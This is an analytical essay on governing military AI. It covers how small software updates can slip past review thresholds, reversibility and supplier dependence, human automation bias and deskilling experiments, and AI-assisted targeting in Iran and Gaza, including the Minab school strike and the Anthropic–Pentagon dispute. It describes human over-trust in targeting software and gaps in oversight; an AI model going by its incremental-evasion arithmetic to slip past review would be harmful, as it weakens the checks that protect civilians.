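Suppose an officer takes 20 minutes to check each target that the software proposes, and the rules require a review only when a single update cuts this time by more than 30 per cent. Five updates then each cut the checking time by 25 per cent. None of them triggers a review, but together they reduce the time to 20 × 0.75⁵, or about 4.7 minutes.

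| Update | Minutes per target | Cut from the previous version | Cut from the original 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | – | – |
| First | 15.0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 11.3 | 25% | 44% |
| Third | 8.4 | 25% | 58% |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 25% | 68% |
| Fifth | 4.7 | 25% | 76% |

The officer now spends 4.7 minutes on each target, less than a quarter of the original 20, and the rule has not required a review. If one new machine had cut the time by that much, the rule would have required a review immediately.

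The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed baseline, here the original 20 minutes. With the same 30 per cent threshold, a review becomes compulsory once checking takes less than 14 minutes, which happens at the second update. Ten smaller updates that each cut the time by 10 per cent would reduce it to about seven minutes, but the fixed baseline would still require a review at the fourth. Updates may be this small even when nobody is trying to evade the rule, because software engineers often prefer small releases, which are easier to test and undo.

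People lose track of gradual change in the same way. An officer who joins the headquarters after the third update will think 8.4 minutes is normal. A baseline also fails if nobody measures it early enough. If the first measurement came after the third update, the threshold would be 5.9 minutes, and the first compulsory review would not come until the fifth update.

Suppose the reviewers approve the second update and make 11.3 minutes the new baseline. By the next review, at the fourth update, checking takes 6.3 minutes. If those reviewers compare 6.3 only with 11.3, they repeat the original mistake at a slower pace. They should also see the 20-minute figure and have to explain why 6.3 minutes is acceptable.

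Officers can also spend less time checking as they come to trust the program, even without an update, so someone would have to repeat the measurement on a schedule, for instance every three months.

A shorter check may be just as thorough. An update may have put the imagery and the intercepted messages on one screen, saving the officer ten minutes of searching. Crossing the threshold only means that someone must find out whether the checks have got worse. Checking time is also easy to fake, since an officer can leave a window open while doing something else. A reviewer would therefore also want to know how many planted errors officers catch when checks take 20 minutes and when they take 4.7.

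### Why reversal cuts both ways

Software updates are easier to undo than hardware purchases. If a new version performs badly, technicians can restore the old one the same day, provided that they kept a copy and that it still works with the current data. A ministry that has bought the wrong vehicle may be stuck with it for 20 years. It makes sense to allow more experiments with changes that are easy to undo.

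But an army can't reverse the staffing changes that follow an update as easily as the update itself. Suppose, continuing the illustration, that planners respond to the fifth update by sending 500 targets a day for checking. At 4.7 minutes each, five officers on eight-hour shifts can do it. A serious error then comes to light, and the commander orders the original version back. It is running by the afternoon, but each check takes 20 minutes again, so the same list needs 21 officers. The other sixteen are in other posts, have left the army or never learned the work. The commander can cut the list by three quarters, accept hasty checks or go back to the faulty version. An official who approved each update because the army could always restore the old program would have overlooked the loss of the staff needed to use it.

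Old hardware in storage is somewhat better protection, because the vehicle, its manuals and its spare parts still exist, but it too needs people who know how to use it. Defense.info compares AI with satellite navigation, which led armed forces to keep teaching soldiers to use a compass and a paper map. This suggests that a force can keep an old skill alive if it decides to. Vetting targets by hand is harder to keep up than map reading, though, because it takes a trained group working together, whereas one soldier can practise map reading alone in an afternoon.

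Replacing one model with another also takes longer than the technical swap, which a source close to Palantir told Scientific American is simple. Each connection to other software has to be removed separately, and the replacement needs its own security approvals. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved after six months, according to Emil Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven had moved months earlier.

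The supplier may also be able to reverse a software change, and at a time that does not suit the force. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can change or withdraw it remotely. It is much less clear whether the supplier can do so on a closed military network. Anthropic told an appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models after they are deployed on such a network and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The court still ruled for the government in September, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

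A supplier without remote access still has some influence. It trains the model, which determines what the model will refuse to do, and a force that rejects an update is left with a model that becomes outdated. Even the right to keep a copy of the old version depends on the contract. Courtney notes that commercial licences can limit use to particular programmes, users or environments.

### The case for replaceable models

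Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should be able to replace any supplier's model without losing control of its own decisions. This control, which they call "decision sovereignty", covers which outputs can inform which actions, which model handles which task, when versions change, what the system will refuse, what it records and who gives final approval.

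A supplier can weaken this control without bad intentions. Wei and Shu describe restrictions built into a model, updates that change its errors, and the bargaining power that comes from being able to withdraw. A supplier may also disclose too little for users to work out why the model withheld something. Finally, staffs and procurement officers can adapt their expectations to whatever the dominant product does well, which is the route closest to gradual dependence.

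Their solution is to place the models inside a system that the state owns.

1. Each model produces its analysis in a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one company's product.
2. Software under state control chooses the model for each task and decides when a case needs a more senior reviewer.
3. The state's own rules determine whether an output can go any further, and a person with the authority to do so approves any action.
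4. The system logs the model, its version and what people did with the output, so that technicians can keep a version fixed, restore an earlier one or bring in a competitor's.

Wei and Shu also want a plan for working in a degraded mode when no suitable model is available. Before buying, a ministry would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

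Parts of this are already American policy, mainly for speed. Hegseth's strategy requires interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. They include Nvidia, whose open models users can inspect and modify. A force that holds its own copy of an open model is better off if the supplier loses interest.

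The principle seems right, but the evidence for this design is thin. Wei and Shu present a conceptual argument with no experiment, and they keep their system's internal methods secret, so readers cannot check how well it would work. The state-owned layer also presents a practical difficulty. Defense.info says AI models are largely interchangeable and the real control lies in the platform that connects them to data, sensors and command networks. In the American case, Palantir built that platform, so the Pentagon could change the model every month and still depend on Palantir.

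Easy replacement also has drawbacks. Each swap is in effect a large update, with new errors for users to learn, and a force that can swap models in a day may do so often and with little testing. Replaceable models also do no more for fallback capacity than having several suppliers does, because a "degraded mode" could equally mean a simpler model or people working by hand. A ministry should find out which its staff mean.

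### Hardware that gains autonomy later

Many systems combine new hardware with software updates. A force buys a machine for one use, and a later update lets it do more by itself.

Suppose an army buys 400 reconnaissance drones. Each carries a camera and needs its own operator, and testers and lawyers approve it on that basis. Two years later, an update lets the drone follow a moving vehicle unaided. The next update lets it recognise types of vehicle and propose them to the artillery as targets. Another lets one operator supervise four drones, so flying the whole fleet takes 100 operators instead of 400. The budget still lists 400 reconnaissance drones, but the army now has a targeting system and too few operators to fly most of the fleet with one operator per drone.

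Adding functions to drones already in service combines disadvantages of software updates and hardware purchases. An update can reach every drone quickly. The military has already paid for the drones, so the new functions look almost free and refusing them looks wasteful. The original approval also makes it seem that somebody has already examined the drone, although that review covered a flying camera without the new functions.

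The way armies organise procurement can make the change harder to see. Courtney explains that AI usually enters the US Army as part of an existing equipment programme. The office that manages a combat vehicle typically also manages an AI targeting aid for it, and plans the contract and tests around the vehicle. That office has more reason to ask whether the aid works in the vehicle than whether gunners across the army are forgetting how to find targets themselves.

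A ministry could deal with some of this at the time of purchase by listing what the machine's sensors and computers might support later and stating which of these functions the approval covers. If the approval didn't cover following a vehicle unaided, an update that added this function would require a new review, however small the update. Assaad and Dorsey similarly argue that a change of function takes a system outside its original approval. The list would never be complete, because operators find uses that nobody predicted, so the ministry would also need to compare the number of operators per drone with the number at purchase.

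### Whether software is always the harder case

Dependence on AI is easier to notice when it comes from new hardware than from software updates, but a government that notices it may still be unable to act. If the government cancels an order after paying for half a fleet, it can face penalties and be left with a half-equipped force. Contracts can run for decades. The factory employs people in particular constituencies, whose representatives will defend the order whatever a review finds. The hardware can also make manual work physically impossible. For example, a new artillery vehicle with two seats cannot carry the five people needed to do the work manually.

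A commander can switch off the simplest decision-support software for a morning and count how many targets the staff can vet by hand. The same test is impossible on a vehicle with no manual controls. A review body could therefore measure fallback capacity more easily and more often for software than for much hardware, if it had permission to interrupt the work.

Large software platforms, however, are becoming politically difficult to remove, as hardware is. Palantir has as much reason to lobby for its Maven contract as a vehicle manufacturer has to defend an order. Anyone who wanted to remove Maven now would face sunk costs and organised resistance. Because its functions also change from one version to the next, Maven is probably harder to govern than either a tank or an ordinary office program.

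The difference matters most for the timing of reviews. Hardware is best reviewed before the ministry signs the contract, because later objections are harder to act on. One thorough review at that point can provide much of the oversight needed. Software that changes every few months has no such moment, so a review body would have to keep repeating the same measurements. A drone fleet or a vehicle that can receive updates would need both a review before the contract and repeated measurements afterward.

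## Experiments on how people rely on AI advice

Most checks on military AI depend at some point on a person deciding whether to believe a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to mistakenly accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice despite evidence that the program is more reliable. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's own combat system, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

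### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and her co-authors describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

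In most rounds, the cadet gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The study compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

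| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |

The first three rows cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The figures in the first two rows look low partly because their totals include rounds with right advice as well as wrong. The third row uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. On either measure, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

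The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of the 1,180 easier rounds they completed, or roughly 519, and the study counts 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, the table may count a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because anyone who switched from a right answer to a wrong one made a mistake.

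It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but concede they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, yet in the adjusted analysis knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time.

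Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public sample barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' habit is a good one if the description is true, but it also makes officers' judgement depend on honest testing, which is a reason to worry about the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

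### The earlier nine-country survey

The comparison group came from a larger survey experiment that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly matched this expectation. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better.

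Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that they had no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The West Point result undermines that assumption. Surveys of the public probably overstate how often trained young officers accept wrong advice, at least when they can check it. However, the later study does not confirm the curve, because knowledge of AI made no measurable difference in its smaller and younger sample.

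### When people cannot check the advice

People did much worse in the simulated drone strikes that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

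When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their rates directly. But it probably matters a great deal that cadets in the easier rounds could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. The participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66), and they were no more confident after switching.

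An army could use such doubts, for example by having officers rate their confidence and sending doubtful cases to a colleague. The ratings may be less useful when officers are tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. They searched sonar scans in four sessions over more than 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible threats, with some false alarms and some misses.

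With the software, detection stayed stable as the participants grew tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also came to trust the software less, although it behaved the same way throughout. The only session without the software took place while everyone was alert, so the experiment can't show whether tired participants would have done just as well without it.

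### Whether people lose skills

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show dependence developing. A study of lost skill would ideally withdraw AI from people who have used it for some time and compare their performance with that of similar people who never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the difference in performance the skilling effect. Suppose analysts who have used targeting software for six months judge 70 of 100 targets correctly without it, while analysts who never had it judge 75 correctly. The skilling effect is then minus five percentage points, and a negative value means people have lost skill. The paper describes the evidence for such losses as "nascent".

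The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

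In that observational study, nobody randomly assigned patients to the "before" and "after" groups, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later group included more men and more sedated patients. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences but did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much doctors find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about as steeply as the main measure, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop. A stronger objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

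A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before.

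The Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial's margin of error also includes a fall of up to about a quarter in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after AI is withdrawn. This would only partly reassure an army, because a headquarters whose software fails without warning is in the same position as the Polish doctors, and its staff might not have months to recover their skills before they have to fight.

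Evidence from aviation is older and also mixed. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, cites research by Casner and Schooler in which airline pilots kept their motor skills but lost some cognitive ones, and 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of the autopilot. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites another study of airline pilots, which found that automation also erodes fine-motor flying skills. The loss of cognitive skills is more relevant to targeting staffs, because vetting a target is mostly cognitive work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of targeting staffs.

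People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without saving significant time. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. That software pointed to something the trainee could then examine, which may teach more than providing a finished answer.

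A unit's results with AI are a poor guide to how well it would perform without AI. In a puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI than they later did alone. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

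People may also learn the software's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. A drill without AI should therefore record which mistakes a staff makes as well as how many targets it vets.

### Tests of remedies

The evidence on training is encouraging but indirect. The West Point study compared two groups that differed in many ways, and nobody randomly assigned cadets to a course on automation bias. An army could run a randomized trial cheaply by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class before the exercise and the other half afterwards.

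Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A one-sentence explanation of why the software chose a target may therefore make an officer more willing to accept a bad target.

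Making people decide before they see the advice is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means requiring users to think before they accept an answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a study that found such steps can reduce overreliance. The cadets and Holbrook's participants all answered before seeing the advice, so neither experiment measures the effect of deciding first. But the drone simulation shows that deciding first is not enough to prevent overreliance, since most participants reversed their decision when the robot disagreed.

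None of these studies tested a second reviewer. If two officers each had an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting wrong advice, the estimate for the cadets, and judged it independently, both would accept it about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they looked at the same misleading image, or the second knew that the first had approved, the chance could be close to 8.3 per cent. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so a colleague's opinion can mislead too. A second reviewer would probably help most when working from different evidence and without seeing the first verdict.

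There is no good estimate of how much time any of these remedies takes. The West Point experiment used fixed time limits, so it can't show how much longer a careful check takes. For example, if writing down an independent judgement takes two minutes, a staff that vets 100 targets a day would need another three hours and 20 minutes of an officer's time.

### What a laboratory leaves out

A headquarters would soon stop using software that was wrong half the time, as the adviser in these experiments was. People check less carefully when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, relays the argument that AI can therefore be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Users of large language models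 may also become more careless over time. Washington Technology reports that researchers at Wharton found users spent less and less time scrutinising results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

An army could plant known errors in an AI's advice to keep its officers alert, but too many would make them rely on the AI too little. Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators of a simulated drone responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system with frequent false alarms.

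The West Point experiment tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. An officer who approves a strike because the software did not mark a nearby school has made an error of omission.

Fatigue is the easiest of the missing conditions to study, as the sonar experiment shows, though one day without sleep does not reproduce the fatigue of a month of war. The effect of rank is harder to study, because cadets answering a survey could ignore the algorithm without contradicting anyone, while a lieutenant may have to reject a target that the commander wants. Orders and procedures can also create overreliance in people who have no bias themselves. In 2003, faulty identification by the automated Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and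 Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying such effects in team experiments, and testing sergeants and more senior officers.

No experiment can reproduce combat. Holbrook's participants saw a reminder that children might die, and their reluctance to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" suggests that they took it seriously, but they knew that nobody would actually die. Real danger might make people more careful or more eager to defer to the software. How much time people have to decide in combat is also disputed. Reports from Gaza described approvals within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

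### Approval, training and workload

The experiments offer the least support for a simple approval step. Holbrook's participants had the final say on every missile, and the robot had told them it could be wrong, yet they gave up many correct answers. The West Point results suggest that approval works better when the officer can compare a recommendation with other evidence. A rule could require the officer to look at the original imagery and record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation.

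The experiments support a limit on workload only indirectly. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits and more obscured aircraft. The harder rounds also always came last, so the survey can't isolate the effect of haste. None of the experiments varied the number of cases per person. The better argument for a limit is still the practical one that independent checks take time.

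A rule requiring training is plausible and probably cheap, but the West Point study doesn't show which part of the cadets' education helped or how long the benefit lasts. Training is also a poor substitute for time and evidence, since a well-trained officer without them is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

Whichever rule a ministry chooses, it would have to measure the results in its own headquarters, with real staffs and over several months. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior official suggested that the pace and urgency of deployment were the reason.

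## AI in targeting in recent wars, and the attempt to replace one supplier

Military staffs have used targeting software under pressure in recent wars, but few measurements have been published. Outsiders mostly rely on officials with a campaign to defend, unnamed investigators and court filings. American use goes back to at least 2019. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the US military used Maven in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in it.

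### Counting targets in Iran

The best-known figure from the war is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000. Just Security writes that the United States reportedly "selected" more than 1,000, ten times as many as staffs could process before Maven. A staff can select a target that nobody strikes, so these may be different counts, and neither account explains who counted the targets.

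A second figure comes from a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Just Security reports that he said a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Officials can be prosecuted for lying under oath, so the count is probably more reliable than one from a press briefing, though no outside body is known to have checked it. The count shows very little about Grok's role, which could have been anything from ranking the targets to summarising background documents that hardly affected the choice.

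Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, has counted 17,000 targets in 40 days, an average of 425 a day. This is a little below the 500 a day in the sworn statement. An outside group can compile announcements and reports of strikes, but it can't see which targets the software proposed.

These figures don't show how much the AI contributed, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders. If Maven could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, as Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed, it could have produced 17,000 in 17 hours, so something else must have limited the pace of strikes over the 40 days. Many of the targets may also have been on American lists for years, and retrieving an old entry is a much smaller contribution than finding a new target.

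The Pentagon has not published how many targets the same staff could have prepared without the AI, or how many of the AI's proposals people rejected, so outsiders can't estimate the AI's share. The AI's accuracy is also unclear. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. The software has changed greatly since then, so those results can't be applied to the war with Iran. At the congressional human rights hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, Military Times reported.

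The most useful evidence of the AI's contribution is about how much time it saved. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry into a strike on a school told Bloomberg that staffs in earlier conflicts took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven helped staffs do much of that work in several minutes. These people spoke anonymously and gave no measurements, but they described the task the AI helped with rather than the number of explosions.

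### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's April count as 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the US government had not confirmed a toll, and quoted a journalist who said all the figures came from Iranian officials.

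The error started with old intelligence. The school stood on land that had belonged to the base, and the Americans still classified it as a military site. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. Bloomberg found that an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Week, a preliminary inquiry in March concluded that Centcom had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

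In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Bloomberg's sources describe a different failure, in which some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since one system may have issued warnings while staff waited for another to do so. The accounts suggest different remedies. Commanders could have to give a written reason for overriding a warning, and staff who expect warnings the software does not give need to learn what it does not check.

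Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. This criticism is of the users, and could be true even if the software worked as designed. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

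If the officials are right, the staff made something close to an error of omission, failing to check because no warning appeared. An ordinary software test might have missed the problem, because testers examine only the functions a program has. To find it, someone would have had to ask the staff what they thought Maven was checking for them.

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function probably makes a similar strike less likely, but it also gives staff a better reason to leave this check to Maven. If analysts stop looking for outdated intelligence themselves, the update will have made the force more dependent on Maven. There is no public figure for how many outdated entries the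 function misses, which a reviewer would want to know.

AI may not have been decisive. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because Hegseth had cut those teams. Staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same wrong entry, but they would have spent hours on the list instead of minutes, and someone might have used that time to look up the school's website. This is a guess, but an investigator with access to the records could test it by checking what each person who handled the target opened and for how long.

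The public still has no official account of the school strike. Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that within days US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. Officials involved say the report has been nearly complete for months. According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in The Straits Times in October, Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back at least until after the elections on 3 November, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. There has been no sign of the report's release since.

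In a report published in September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The duty to verify applies regardless of how a staff compiles its target list. The only evidence that people relied too much on AI comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. No public finding establishes or rules out that AI caused the strike.

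### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed account of how quickly people approve AI-proposed targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

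At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people an hour, or all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If one in ten markings was wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and checking only their sex would catch very few of them. The time estimate assumes that every officer worked at the speed one of them described, which the report does not establish.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

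The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Just Security, relying on such reporting, writes that operators often treated the system's recommendations as though a person had made the decision. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of approval within seconds. Nobody outside the Israeli military has published records that would settle the question, such as how long each officer spent on each case and what share of cases were rejected. Without such records, the 20-second figure remains one officer's first-hand but unverified description.

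### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The reporting from Minab and Gaza is about military staffs that could use their software. In 2026 the Pentagon banned one of its suppliers, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see what happens when a force has to give up some of its software.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes American defence and intelligence agencies' use of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which began in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and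 mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He offered several times to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits.

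The Pentagon held that only the law should limit how it uses a product, and that no company should have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary, wrote in a March memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

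Michael's concern about the phone call has some merit, because an officer who needs an exception during an attack can't wait for a company to answer. But the call would have been necessary only for uses the contract already ruled out, and a military that wanted those uses could have planned from the start to handle them by other means.

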